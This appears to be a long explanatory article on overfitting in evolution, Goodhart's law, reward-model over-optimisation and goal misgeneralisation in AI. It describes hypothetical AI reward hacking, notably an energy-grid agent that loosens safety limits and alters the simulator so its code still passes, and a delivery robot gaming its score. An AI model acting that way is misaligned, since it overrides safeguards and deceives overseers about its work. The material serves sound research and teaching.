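Trade-offs should appear early, when the bacteria are adapting fastest, and should often be the same in different populations. Damage from accumulated mutations should appear slowly and be greatest in populations with high mutation rates. The experiment can test this because several populations developed faults in DNA repair that can raise the mutation rate about a hundredfold.

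Cooper and Lenski first examined the question at 20,000 generations by measuring the bacteria's respiration on 95 carbon sources. Many losses were shared between populations, and the populations with high mutation rates were not significantly worse than the others, so they concluded that trade-offs were the main cause.

Leiby and Marx (2014), in *Metabolic Erosion Primarily Through Mutation Accumulation, and Not Tradeoffs, Drives Limited Evolution*, reached a different conclusion by measuring growth directly. Respiration was a poor guide to growth, since it had declined even on glucose, where the bacteria had clearly improved. At 20,000 generations, there were 165 cases in which a population grew faster than the ancestor on some alternative food and 99 in which it grew more slowly. By 50,000 generations, populations grew faster in 119 cases and more slowly in 167.

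Most of the later losses were in populations with high mutation rates, which grew more slowly in 115 cases and faster in only 39. The other populations still had more gains (80) than losses (52). This strongly suggests that accumulated mutations caused most of the specialisation.

Leiby and Marx also found a sign that some of the damage came from mutations that made proteins less stable. Many random mutations have this effect, and unstable proteins often work better in cooler conditions. In 61 cases, a population with a high mutation rate could no longer grow on a food at 37°C, the temperature of the flasks. At 30°C, growth returned in 35 of these cases.

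Trade-offs still explain some losses. All the populations lost the ability to use the sugar ribose early in the experiment. *Insertion-sequence-mediated mutations both promote and constrain evolvability during a long-term experiment* reports that deleting the genes for using ribose raises fitness on glucose by about 1–2%. Cooper, who helped produce the earlier result, now accepts that both processes contributed.

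Only the trade-offs closely resemble overfitting, because the bacteria gained nothing in the flask when an unused gene decayed. That decay is more like a model losing old skills when developers train it on a new task. *Implications From the Analogous Relationship Between Evolutionary and Learning Processes* (Leong, Imaizumi and colleagues, 2025) points out that this loss was a common problem in older systems.

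Some of the bacteria also came to depend on an arbitrary feature of the flask, the citrate in the growth medium. Only one population has evolved the ability to use citrate as food, but *Multiple long-term, experimentally-evolved populations of Escherichia coli acquire dependence upon citrate* reports that several came to need it for their best growth on glucose, because it helps them obtain iron. Citrate was in every flask every day, so the dependence does no harm unless someone changes the medium.

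### Rare disasters and long-run growth

Leong and colleagues' main example of overfitting in nature is ground-nesting birds. Camouflage helps protect their nests from predators, but occasional floods destroy the nests. Many of these birds keep nesting on the ground and have little ability to adjust to such rare events.

Whether this is overfitting depends on how often floods occurred in the past. If floods have always been this frequent and ground nests still produce more descendants in the long run, nesting on the ground is a good strategy despite the losses. If the birds' ancestors happened to live through an unusually dry period, selection has overfitted the population to that period. If floods have recently become more common, the problem is distribution shift.

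An example with invented numbers shows how these cases differ. On average, one year in ten is bad because the whole area floods. A specialist nests on the ground, and its population is multiplied by 1.5 in a good year and 0.2 in a bad one. A generalist nests higher up, where more predators find it, and its population is multiplied by 1.3 in a good year and 1.0 in a bad one.

The specialist has the higher average multiplier:

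- specialist: 0.9 × 1.5 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 1.37
- generalist: 0.9 × 1.3 + 0.1 × 1.0 = 1.27

But a population's growth from year to year is a product, not a sum. In a typical decade with nine good years and one bad one, the specialist multiplies by 1.5⁹ × 0.2, or about 7.7, and the generalist by 1.3⁹, or about 10.6. The long-run growth rate per year is the tenth root of each:

- specialist: 1.5^0.9 × 0.2^0.1 ≈ 1.23
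- generalist: 1.3^0.9 × 1.0^0.1 ≈ 1.27

One bad year cuts the specialist's numbers to a fifth while the generalist's stay the same, and the specialist needs more than eleven good years to make up the difference. With one bad year in ten, another usually comes before the specialist has caught up.

Over a shorter period, the specialist may do much better. The chance of 20 good years in a row is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%, and in such a run the specialist population grows by about 17 times as much as the generalist population. If the two began in equal numbers, about 95% of the birds would then be specialists. Even with one bad year in the 20, specialists would outnumber generalists by about three to one. The specialist therefore has a 39% chance of being ahead after 20 years, but only about a 20% chance after 200. In a small population, the generalists might die out during a run of good years, leaving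 none when the floods return.

The two strategies grow equally fast if about one year in twelve (8%) is bad. Suppose that only one year in fifteen used to be bad. The specialist was then the better strategy, so selection favoured it. If the climate changes so that one year in ten is bad, the generalist becomes the better strategy, although neither bird has changed.

All this assumes that a flood hits every nest at once. If floods were local and each year destroyed a different tenth of the nests, the good and bad outcomes would average out within the year. The specialist would then multiply by about 1.37 every year and outgrow the generalist.

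**Bet-hedging** is a strategy that accepts a lower average in exchange for smaller losses in bad years. The generalist does this by being safer in every nest. A lineage can also hedge by producing a mixture. Suppose half of every bird's young nest on the ground and half nest higher up, whatever their parent did. The lineage multiplies by 1.4 in good years and 0.6 in bad ones, so its long-run growth is about 1.29 a year. This beats both pure strategies, though the specialist still grows faster during a run of good years.

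Experiments have found disadvantages to being a generalist, but not in every case. *Fluctuating selection facilitates the discovery of broadly effective but difficult to reach* reports that yeast that evolved in changing conditions was less fit in each of two conditions than yeast that had evolved only in that condition. *Effective specialist or jack of all trades?* compared populations of a crop pest from stable and changing environments. The population kept on wheat did worse on barley than populations from a changing environment, but the population kept on barley did no worse on wheat.

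### Extinction risk in specialists

If specialists tend to do well until conditions change, they should then be more likely to die out. In *Global patterns and drivers of extinction risk in island endemic terrestrial vertebrates*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared 7,569 island-only species of land vertebrate with about 24,300 others. Since 1500, 3.12% of the island species have died out, against 0.30% of the others. A further 34% of the island species are under threat, compared with 19.3% of the others. Species isolated for a long time often lose defensive traits, which does little harm until people arrive with rats and cats.

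Island species may not be specialists, and a small range puts a species at risk for other reasons too, so Zhang and colleagues also looked at how many habitats each species uses. Among island species, those using fewer habitats generally faced a higher risk, even when the researchers excluded species classed as threatened because of a small range. This relationship was weaker in mammals. Amphibians on islands were not at significantly higher risk than amphibians elsewhere.

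Evidence about diet is more mixed. *The Perils of Picky Eating* (Boyles and Storm, 2007) found that among 44 species of insect-eating bats, those of conservation concern were more likely to have specialised diets. But the review *Are specialists at risk under environmental change?* found that extinction risk was less consistently linked to specialisation in diet than to specialisation in habitat.

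Balisi, Casey and Van Valkenburgh (2018), in *Dietary specialization is linked to reduced species durations*, studied fossils from 40 million years of the dog family in North America. Species that ate mostly meat and species that ate mostly other food both tended to last less time than species with a mixed diet. Specialists often lose teeth they no longer need, such as the back molars that grind plants. Lost teeth rarely evolve again, so evolution can only modify the teeth that remain. Balisi and colleagues suggest that this reduces the descendants' ability to evolve.

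The disadvantage may appear only in larger groups of related species. Balisi and Van Valkenburgh (2020), in *Iterative evolution of large-bodied hypercarnivory in canids benefits species but not clades*, concluded that becoming a large meat-eater helped individual species in the dog family but not the wider groups they belonged to. All these studies are correlational, so none can rule out that some other feature of specialists makes them die out.

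### Where the comparison breaks down

Unlike a model with frozen parameters, a population keeps adapting after its environment changes. If floods become more common, the birds that nest higher up leave more descendants, and the population changes without anyone having to notice the problem. The delivery robot will brake the same way on its hundredth icy morning as on its first, unless the company retrains it. But a company that notices the fault could retrain its robot in a week, while adaptation takes generations, and the population has to survive that long. Zhang and colleagues note that human activity now changes environments much faster than many species can adapt.

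Variation within a population also helps it adapt when the environment changes. Even after 20 good years, about one bird in twenty in the example still nests higher up, and its descendants can replace the others if floods become frequent. A thousand robots with identical parameters lack this variation, so if one can't handle a street, none of them can. The company could keep several different models in service, but would probably have to accept lower average performance, as a bet-hedging lineage does. That could be hard to justify if competitors have a better record this summer. Kouvaris and colleagues represented a whole population by one average genotype, so their simulation omits this variation and is more like training a single model than the evolution of a real population.

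Designers can also choose the training conditions. A bird population may go 20 years without a flood, but a company that knows its robot may encounter ice can put ice in half of its simulated runs and penalise a crash as heavily as it likes. It can even train on disasters that no population could survive. A flood that kills every bird leaves no descendants to inherit a better nesting habit, but a robot can crash a million times in simulation, and each crash can improve the next version.

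## Goodhart's law: how optimising a measure changes the conditions under which it was reliable

The company can run millions of simulated deliveries, but the longer it searches for high scores, the more likely it is to find a behaviour that earns one in a way it never wanted. Suppose it checks its proxy, the on-time delivery score, against 500 ordinary ways of delivering and finds that the behaviours with higher scores also get more parcels to people undamaged. But one behaviour in 10,000 is tipping parcels over the fence, and it outscores all the others. If training compares 100 behaviours picked at random, it has about a 1% chance of including this one, but if it compares 100,000, it will almost certainly include it and keep it.

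The streets, the weather and the customers are the same in both searches, but the company checked its proxy on ordinary behaviours and now relies on it for a very unusual one. If x is a behaviour and y is how well it serves the customers, the optimiser has changed P(x) while P(y | x) has stayed the same. This is covariate shift, caused by the search itself. A strong optimiser also tends to move towards options where the proxy and the goal diverge, because an inflated proxy score can put an option at the top of the ranking.

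**Goodhart's law** is the tendency of a measure to stop tracking its goal once the measure is optimised. The economist Charles Goodhart observed this in monetary policy in 1975, and the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern gave the law its usual wording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) distinguish weak Goodhart, where further optimisation of the proxy no longer helps the goal, from strong Goodhart, where it harms the goal.

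### Overfitting as a special case

Overfitting is an instance of Goodhart's law if the training score is the proxy and long-run performance is the goal. El-Mhamdi and Hoang treat it this way, as do Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. For example, when the company picked the highest-scoring of 20 equally good versions, it was selecting for luck.

Using more runs reduces the effect of luck, and testing on held-back runs shows how much of that effect remains. Neither step helps in the fence example, where the score itself rewards the wrong behaviour. Double descent in very large networks shows that fitting the training score more closely doesn't always do harm.

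### Four variants

Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, describe four mechanisms behind Goodhart's law, following a classification by David Manheim and Garrabrant.

In **regressional** Goodhart, the proxy is imperfectly correlated with the goal, so the top scorers owe their position partly to chance. A basketball coach who picks the tallest candidates gets a better team than one who picks at random, but a worse team than he would expect from their height alone. This can happen without any distribution shift, because the relation between height and ability can be the same for the chosen players as for everyone else.

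In **extremal** Goodhart, optimisation moves outside the range in which the correlation held, which is covariate shift, as in the fence example. Gao and colleagues give the example of answer length. If longer answers were better in all the cases that people compared, a system trained on their choices may keep giving higher scores to longer answers, however long they get, and optimising that score then produces answers that are far too long.

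In **causal** Goodhart, someone pursues a goal by acting on a proxy that doesn't cause it. Umbrellas are a good sign of rain, but carrying one won't make it rain. Acting on the proxy also changes what it indicates. If farmers carried umbrellas to end a drought, an umbrella would no longer be a sign of rain. This is concept shift, because the same input now has a different right answer.

In **adversarial** Goodhart, other agents manipulate the proxy. If the delivery company ranks shops by how quickly they have parcels ready, a shop can mark its parcels as ready before packing them. This is also a shift, and it happens because the shops know about the measure. Demski and Garrabrant add that a search through a large enough space may itself find options that behave like adversaries.

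They suggest that as optimisation increases, regressional Goodhart effects tend to appear first, followed by causal, extremal and then adversarial ones. A developer who tests a proxy under weak optimisation may therefore see only the mildest problem.

### A measure with an error in it

El-Mhamdi and Hoang write M = G + ξ, where M is the measure, G is the goal and ξ is the discrepancy between them. They model optimisation as keeping only the options with the highest values of M, and calculate how G changes as the share of options kept gets smaller.

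Suppose G and ξ are independent and both follow normal distributions with mean zero and equal variance. An option that scores 4 then owes on average half its score to the goal and half to the discrepancy, so its expected goal value is 2. For normal distributions in general, with both means at zero, the expected value is

E[G | M = m] = m · Var(G) / (Var(G) + Var(ξ))

Anyone who takes the score of 4 at face value will probably be disappointed, because the option that looks best is usually worse than it looks. This effect is called the **optimiser's curse**. Selecting for a higher score still helps, since an option that scores 6 has an expected goal value of 3. Some other kind of error or mechanism is needed to explain why selecting for a higher score would ever lower the goal value in absolute terms.

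The correlation between M and G weakens as selection gets stricter. In this example, it is 0.71 across all options but only about 0.3 within the top 1% by M. Those top options still have an average goal value about 1.9 standard deviations above the mean.

Demski and Garrabrant note that a Bayesian estimate, which allows for the noise, removes the predictable disappointment. Someone who expects 2 from a score of 4 will be right on average. This correction often leaves the choice unchanged, but they give a case in which it helps. Let the goal value G have a variance of 1, and let the discrepancy be either +10 or −10 with equal probability. A score of 9.5 almost certainly means a goal value of −0.5 with 10 added, and a score of −9 means a goal value of 1 with 10 subtracted, so the option with the much lower score is better. The correction requires knowing how the errors are distributed.

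### Heavy tails

In a heavy-tailed distribution, extreme values are much more common than in a normal one. Suppose the quality of the robot's possible behaviours follows a normal distribution, but a simulator fault adds 100 points to the score of one behaviour in 1,000, regardless of its quality. If the company keeps the top 10% by score, their average quality is about 1.7 standard deviations above the mean. If it keeps the top 1%, the average rises to 2.4. If it keeps only the top 0.1%, every behaviour it keeps is there because of the fault, and their average quality is no better than if the company had chosen at random.

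El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove a similar result for a goal spread evenly between 0 and 1 and a discrepancy that follows a power law, with a probability density proportional to x^(−β). An option with goal value g passes a high threshold m only if its discrepancy is at least m − g. The average score of such options is then

m + (m − g)/(β − 2)

With β = 3.5 and a threshold of 3, the worst options that pass score 5 on average and the best score 4.3, so above the threshold a higher score is a sign of a worse option. As selection gets stricter, the expected goal value first rises and then falls back to the average for unselected options.

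As long as the discrepancy between the measure and the goal is independent of the goal, selecting options that score above a threshold can't reduce their expected goal value below the average for all options. A better option can pass any threshold with a smaller discrepancy, so it is always at least as likely to pass as a worse one. In this model, strong Goodhart means losing the gains from earlier selection.

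From the power-law case, El-Mhamdi and Hoang derive a rule of thumb. If ρ is the correlation between measure and goal, it can be counterproductive to keep a smaller share of the options than

√(1/ρ² − 1)

With a correlation of 0.9, the recommended limit on selection is the top 49% (the formula gives 48%). With 0.99, the limit is the top 14%. Selecting the top 1% safely would require a correlation of 0.99995.

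These alarming figures assume that the discrepancy is heavy-tailed and independent of the goal, and that the goal is bounded. If both follow normal distributions and the correlation is 0.99, the limit is roughly the best one in 50 billion by the same paper's estimate, and the goal keeps rising even beyond that. If the discrepancy is exponential, with a tail between these two cases, the goal levels off, which is weak Goodhart. A heavy-tailed goal also helps. In one example where the discrepancy had a still heavier tail, harm began at about the best one in 4 million, compared with near one in 256 under the rule of thumb.

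A high correlation is therefore poor evidence of how far a company can safely optimise its measure. The company also needs to know how often the measure is badly wrong, and 500 ordinary deliveries may not include any such cases.

### Errors that favour bad options

It is often unrealistic to assume that the error in a score is independent of the true value. A robot that tips parcels over the fence scores well because it skips the careful part of the job, and skipping that part causes both the large error in the score and the low value to the customer.

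Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop the assumption that the goal and the discrepancy are independent. When both are normally distributed and the goal varies more than the discrepancy, the expected goal value keeps rising under optimisation even if the two are correlated. They call this "benign" Goodhart because the measure becomes less informative among the top options but the expected goal value does not fall.

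Their heavy-tailed example has a much worse outcome. The goal follows an exponential distribution, so its lowest possible value is zero, and large discrepancies occur mainly where the goal is low. As the threshold rises, the expected goal value falls towards zero, which is worse than choosing at random. It falls faster when the discrepancy has a lighter tail, because in this construction a given large discrepancy is then stronger evidence of a low goal value. The expected goal value shrinks in proportion to 1/m^(b−1), where m is the threshold and a larger b means a lighter tail. Doubling the threshold divides the expected goal value by 4 if b is 3, and by 16 if b is 5. Other forms of dependence could behave differently, so the example doesn't show that lighter tails are worse in general.

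El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct an even more extreme case, in which the discrepancy between measure and goal averages zero at every goal value but has its heaviest tail where the goal is worst. As the measure is optimised further, the expected goal value falls without limit.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang also simulated a recommender whose users come to prefer whatever they have already seen. The measure underestimated this effect. Across 100,000 versions of the recommender, the correlation between measure and goal was 0.8. The best version had a goal value of 56,539, but the version that scored highest on the measure had a goal value of only 986. The simulation was deliberately simple, and they call it suggestive rather than compelling.

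### Over-optimised reward models

To make a language model more helpful, developers commonly ask people to choose the better of two answers and train a second model, the reward model, to predict their choices. They then optimise the language model for the reward model's score, a proxy for what people want.

Gao and colleagues measured the effect of optimising a proxy too far. Collecting enough human judgements was too expensive, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they used most of these labels to train smaller proxy models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a language model against each proxy and scored the results with the gold model.

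They used two methods of optimisation. One was reinforcement learning. The other, called best-of-n, generates n answers to each prompt and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. To measure how far optimisation had gone, they used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the original model and the optimised one. It is zero when both give every answer with the same probability, and for best-of-n it is ln n − (n − 1)/n. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence, they found that the gold score R followed

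- best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β ln d)

where α and β depend on the proxy model and the method. The gold score rises at first, peaks and then falls, while the proxy score continues to climb. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, the best-of-n curve peaks at d = 2, or about 150 answers per prompt. The whole gain disappears at d = 4, but reaching that point takes about 24 million answers.

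Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula from experiments with up to 1,000 answers and tested its predictions with up to 60,000. Larger reward models and more training comparisons gave better gold scores, although models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. They attribute the fall in the gold score mainly to extremal Goodhart, since optimisation produces answers unlike those the reward model learned from. They rule out regressional Goodhart with normal noise as the only cause, because if it were, the gold score would always rise with the proxy score.

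These experiments used models from the GPT-3 family, so the coefficients are mainly of historical interest. The gold model also stood in for human judges, so the results leave out any error people make by choosing an answer that merely looks good.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the approach with newer models and concentrated on the amount of preference data. Their gold model had 70 billion parameters and their proxies had between 0.6 and 4 billion. They generated 600 answers to each of 1,000 prompts, which gave up to 300,000 comparisons. The gain in gold score was roughly proportional to

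√min(log M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence that the developers allow. This formula accounted for between 97% and 99% of the variation in the results.

The logarithm arises because M comparisons can involve at most 2M different answers. If the quality of answers follows a normal distribution, the expected quality of the best of 2M answers is at most about √(2 ln 2M) standard deviations above the mean, and even perfect use of the comparisons could do no better. Once K reaches about log M, the data can't support any further gain, and more optimisation risks making the answers worse. More data lets developers optimise further, but the safe amount grows very slowly. Going from 1,000 comparisons to a million doubles log M, which raises the greatest possible gain by only about 41%.

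Other work suggests the problem is widespread but doesn't always follow the same curve. A survey, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), reports similar deterioration in methods that train directly on people's choices without a separate reward model. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that a proxy which adds the same constant to every true score is inaccurate but harmless, since it ranks all answers correctly. It also cites an analysis by Khalaf and colleagues in which the true reward can rise throughout, fall from the start, or fall and then recover, depending on the conditions. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) derives a gap between optimising the gold reward and optimising the proxy. This gap depends on the proxy's mean squared error and grows as developers weaken the penalty on KL divergence. The derivation assumes that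 the proxy is right on average, so it doesn't cover a systematic bias such as a preference for long answers.

### A catastrophe theorem

In all these experiments, the damage is limited to poor answers. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) ask when optimising a proxy would instead lead to a catastrophe. They consider **consequentialist** objectives, which score only the outcome, not how the agent brought it about.

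One definition of catastrophe compares the results of random actions with those of a random goal. A humanoid robot that acts at random will probably fall over and lie there, which is useless but harmless. A superintelligent robot that pursues a randomly chosen goal with full knowledge of how the world works may rearrange the world into something no person would want. A catastrophe is any result below some threshold between these two levels, and so worse than leaving the robot untrained.

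The theorem gives the least information about people's preferences that a proxy must contain for its expected result to stay above the threshold:

information ≥ (1/p) · D

Here p is the attainability. A capable agent trying to produce a given outcome would succeed with some probability, and p is the largest such probability over all outcomes. D is a KL divergence that compares the threshold with the level reached by optimising a random goal, and it grows as acceptable outcomes become rarer.

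A simple example shows where the factor 1/p comes from. Suppose outcomes fall into 1,000 groups, only one of which will be attainable, and the designers don't know which one. The agent will pick the attainable outcome with the highest proxy score. The proxy is therefore safe only if the highest-scoring outcome in almost every group is acceptable, so the designers must supply roughly 1,000 times as much information as they would for one group.

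The size of the bound depends heavily on p. Suppose the threshold is 0.5 on a scale where the best outcome is 1, and the level for a random goal, including an allowance for its variation, is 0.01. Then D is about 2.3 bits. If p is one in a billion, the proxy needs at least 2.3 billion bits. Each comparison between two answers supplies at most one bit, so reaching that total would take thousands of times as many comparisons as Aouad and colleagues used. But if p is one in 1,000, about 2,300 bits might be enough, and a short written instruction can contain more than that.

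Marklund and colleagues think realistic cases far exceed either figure. For a coding agent that runs a company's software, they suggest that specifying one outcome could take terabytes, and that the designers might need to specify millions or billions of them. In one example, the agent manages an energy grid and its proxy counts power cuts and passed simulation tests. Most cuts are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety limits that trigger them, then alters the simulator so its code still passes. The designers could correct this fault once they noticed it, but there would be too many possible faults to exclude in advance.

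The main theorem assumes that the value of one outcome gives no information about the value of any other. Human preferences don't fit this assumption, since someone who dislikes one broken parcel will dislike the next one too. Marklund and colleagues extend the theorem to groups of outcomes that all have the same value, where p is now the attainability of a whole group. They argue that grouping wouldn't help much, because similar outcomes are about equally attainable. In the extreme case they analyse, each outcome in a group is attainable exactly when all the others are.

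A broad group such as "the parcel arrives and nobody is hurt" doesn't fit that case. A closed road rules out some of the ways it could happen but leaves many others, so a capable robot could almost always achieve one of them. If a short description could reliably pick out such a group, p would be close to 1 and the bound would be small. So how worrying the theorem is depends on whether designers can give a proxy broad categories like "hurt" that stay accurate under strong optimisation. The theorem doesn't settle this, and Marklund and colleagues leave a fuller treatment of generalisation to future work.

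Two other conditions limit what the result implies for present systems. First, it assumes that the agent knows its environment and finds the policy with the highest expected proxy score, whereas developers usually stop training early and then freeze the parameters. Marklund and colleagues acknowledge that a system trained this way isn't explicitly optimising a consequentialist objective when people use it. Second, the result assumes that the designers fix the proxy before the agent learns about its environment. If they can correct the proxy as they watch the agent work, or if the agent can ask about cases it is unsure of, they don't have to supply all the information in advance.

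A second result, which they call Goldilocks' law, concerns agents with limited capability. Instead of letting the agent maximise the proxy outright, they give it the objective

λ · (expected proxy score) − (KL divergence from harmless uninformed behaviour)

where λ is the optimisation pressure. However little information the designers may convey, there is some proxy and some positive λ for which the agent does better than it would with no information at all. The only further condition is that some of the best uninformed policies sometimes turn out better than others. So a moderately capable agent can be useful with a proxy that would be disastrous for a perfect optimiser. But the theorem only shows that a suitable proxy and pressure exist. It doesn't show how large the benefit is, how to find the right λ, or that every proxy has one.

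### Limits on optimisation pressure

If optimising too strongly causes harm, an obvious remedy is to optimise less. Developers do this by penalising KL divergence from the original model or by stopping training early. Gao and colleagues found that the penalty had much the same effect as stopping early. It limited how far the model diverged but did not measurably improve the gold score at any given divergence. They warn that this finding may depend on the details of their set-up.

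A small KL divergence is not always safe. Majka and El-Mhamdi cite a proof that, if proxy scores are heavy-tailed, there is always a policy with a very high proxy score, a small divergence and a low true reward. Such a policy can give slightly more probability to answers with enormous scores, which greatly raises the average score but barely changes the divergence. The result of Aouad and colleagues is more reassuring, but their theory assumes that true rewards are normally distributed.

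Designers can also limit optimisation with a **quantilizer**. They start with a set of behaviours they trust on average, such as those of human couriers, and the quantilizer picks at random from the top fraction f of these by proxy score. Demski and Garrabrant explain that if the proxy's average error over the trusted set is at most c, the proxy overestimates the value of the quantilizer's choices by at most c/f on average.

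Suppose one in 10,000 of a courier robot's possible behaviours is disastrous but has the highest score. A maximiser always chooses it. A quantilizer that picks at random from the top 1% of behaviours chooses it 1% of the time, and one that picks from the top 10% chooses it 0.1% of the time. Over 100 independent choices, the chance of at least one disaster is about 63% for the first quantilizer and 10% for the second. A setting that seems safe for one decision may therefore be too risky for a robot that will work for years.

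Demski and Garrabrant point out other weaknesses. It is unclear where the trusted set would come from or how to estimate c. Lowering f appears to improve performance until the method fails, possibly without warning. A quantilizer also has no reason to build successors that are quantilizers.

Instead of stopping early, developers can renew the proxy by training a new reward model on fresh human judgements of the language model's latest answers, so that it covers the range of those answers. Gao and colleagues calculate that splitting the same amount of reinforcement learning into k rounds, each with a new reward model, would raise the final gold score by βd ln k. This assumes that α and β stay the same in every round and that the distances d add up. Retraining does not help against regressional Goodhart, and people have to supply new judgements for every round.

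Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, call for a firm limit on the optimisation of general-purpose AI. They argue that developers can never specify or train in exactly the goal they intend, and that nobody can tell in advance how much optimisation will make the remaining difference harmful. They consider strong Goodhart the plausible default. El-Mhamdi and Hoang's models only partly support this, because whether optimisation does harm depends on how the errors are distributed, and it may do none if they are normally distributed. Gao and colleagues could predict where their curves would peak, but only because they had a gold score to check against, and no such score exists for everything people want from a general-purpose system. The uncertainty about where harm begins is a better argument for caution than the claim that strong Goodhart is the default.

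Caution has a drawback, as Marklund and colleagues acknowledge. People want powerful optimisers partly to find solutions that nobody has thought of, such as a cure for a disease. If the delivery company restricts its robot to behaviours that human couriers already use, the robot will rarely throw parcels over fences, but it also won't discover a better way to deliver them.

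## When the skills carry over to new conditions and the goal does not

Suppose the company fixes its score so that a robot gains nothing by tipping parcels over fences. On every street in the training city, the score now rewards exactly what the company wants. The robot can still learn the wrong goal. For example, the planner that learned to seek yellow things where every locker was yellow would take parcels to yellow skips in a city with green lockers.

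### Skill and goal as separate questions

In *2-D Robustness*, Mikulik (2019) proposed judging a system's robustness on two scales instead of one. The system's skill is robust if it stays competent when conditions change, and its goal is robust if it keeps pursuing the same thing. Either can fail while the other holds, so there are four possible results for the robot in the new city.

| | Goal carries over | Goal does not carry over |
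|---|---|---|
| **Skill carries over** | Delivers parcels to the green lockers | Drives efficiently to a yellow skip and leaves the parcel there |
| **Skill does not carry over** | Heads for the lockers but gets stuck on the tram lines | Heads for a skip but gets stuck on the tram lines |

Three of these robots deliver nothing, so they get the same delivery score even though they fail in different ways. The robot that slid into the road on ice had the right goal, but it could have killed someone. Heavy machines like it are an exception to CeSIA's view that the two cases in the bottom row are not particularly concerning because an incompetent agent can't do much damage.

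An agent with a wrong goal can do more harm as its skill increases. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) point out in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that incompetence leads only to accidents, whereas an agent with a wrong goal can use its skills to reach arbitrarily bad states. A delivery robot stuck on the tram lines ruins one delivery and somebody soon moves it, but one that drives well and has the wrong goal could leave a thousand parcels in skips and find its way round a barrier put up to stop it.

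### A definition

Langosco and colleagues call the top-right case **goal misgeneralisation**. Developers train an agent on a reward R, the intended objective. The agent misgeneralises if, under new conditions, it still acts capably but earns little of R because it appears to optimise a different reward R′, its behavioural objective. R is a correct measure and the agent scores badly on it, whereas the robot in the fence example scored highly on a faulty measure. The agent also learned the wrong goal in training, whereas in goal drift an agent gradually departs from its assigned goal during a long task.

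To make "act capably" precise, Langosco and colleagues compare two explanations of an agent's path τ, the sequence of situations it passes through and actions it takes. On one explanation the path comes from an agent pursuing some goal R. On the other it comes from a "device" d, a fixed rule with no aim. With η for the prior probability of each goal or device, the two explanations give the path these probabilities:

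- agent: Σ p(τ | R) η(R), summed over goals
- device: Σ p(τ | d) η(d), summed over devices

A system misgeneralises its goal if it earns low reward in the new conditions and its paths are, on average, more probable under the explanation that it is an agent than under the explanation that it is not. This test worked as intended in a small grid world where any open square could be the goal. It assigned a probability above 99.9% of being an agent to a system that headed for the goal's old position, and about 7% to a system that had memorised one route and moved at random everywhere else.

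The sums become unmanageable in large environments, and it is hard to choose a prior over the possible goals. So in their main experiments, Langosco and colleagues proposed a plausible goal and checked whether the behaviour fitted it.

### The moved coin

The best known of these experiments uses CoinRun, the platform game in which Cobbe and colleagues had measured overfitting. In training, the coin was the only source of reward and was always at the far right of the level, next to a wall. The levels varied so much that the agent had to learn to jump and dodge instead of just memorising a route. Langosco and colleagues then put the coin in random places. The agent still avoided the obstacles, but it generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. Across their experiments, such results were consistent over ten random seeds.

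The trained agent missed the coin less often than would a player that couldn't see it and hit it only by accident, so the agent did not ignore the coin altogether.

The agent could have learned to go right or to go to the wall, so the researchers made the wall passable. The agent reached the wall 114 times and went through it every time, which suggests that it had learned to go right. But the training method also produces a critic, which estimates future reward and guides the learning of the part that acts. The critic's estimates were highest when the agent was touching the wall, and the coin's presence did not significantly change them. One training run had therefore produced two different proxies for the coin.

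Placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels greatly reduced the problem, and doing so in a larger share reduced it further. An agent that ran past the coin in those levels earned nothing, so training now favoured the goal of reaching the coin over the other goal.

### What decides between two goals

In the original training levels, "get the coin" and "go right" always earned the same reward. Training adjusts the agent's parameters only in response to reward, so which goal the agent learned depended on the learner's **inductive bias**, its built-in tendency to favour some solutions over others that do equally well in training.

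Langosco and colleagues list two preconditions for goal misgeneralisation. Training must be varied enough to produce robust skills, and some proxy must correlate with the intended goal in training but diverge from it later. Both preconditions are common. They expect learners to favour proxies that are simpler than the intended goal or that are rewarded more often. They compare this with humans, who care more about food and love than about having as many descendants as possible.

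Another of their experiments fits this expectation. They trained a mouse in mazes with twice as many chests as keys. It earned reward only for opening chests, and each chest used up one key. When they reversed the ratio, the mouse went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half the keys were useless. Keys were scarce in training and every key led to a reward, so collecting them had been a good strategy.

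Predicting the bias in advance is harder. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line, then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It went to the gem 89% of the time, so it followed colour. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) also trained agents to find coloured shapes in mazes, but found that shape usually mattered more than colour. Both studies used image-processing networks trained by reinforcement, so the bias evidently depends on finer details, such as the network's design or the particular shapes and colours.

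Brown and Young trained 108 agents, some to seek one object and others to seek two in sequence. They then had each agent choose between every pair of 24 objects, including some with shapes and a colour absent from training. Nothing in training had rewarded a preference between two objects, but the agents' choices were still fairly consistent. For about 90% of the pairs not used to fit the scores, a single score for each object correctly predicted which one an agent would choose more often.

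The agents' preferences also depended on the order of training. After training on a second object, the agents were still drawn to features of the first, even those the second lacked. If the two objects shared a feature, the agents came to value it more, and they learned to value the second object's new feature much less than they otherwise would have. A delivery robot trained first on yellow lockers might therefore still prefer yellow after training on lockers of other colours.

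### Training on the levels of greatest regret

Moving the coin worked because the researchers already knew which two goals they had to separate. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, studied a way to find such levels without knowing the proxy beforehand. Let V be the average reward, on a scale from 0 to 1, that an agent earns on a level when it follows a given policy, or rule for choosing actions. The **regret** on that level is

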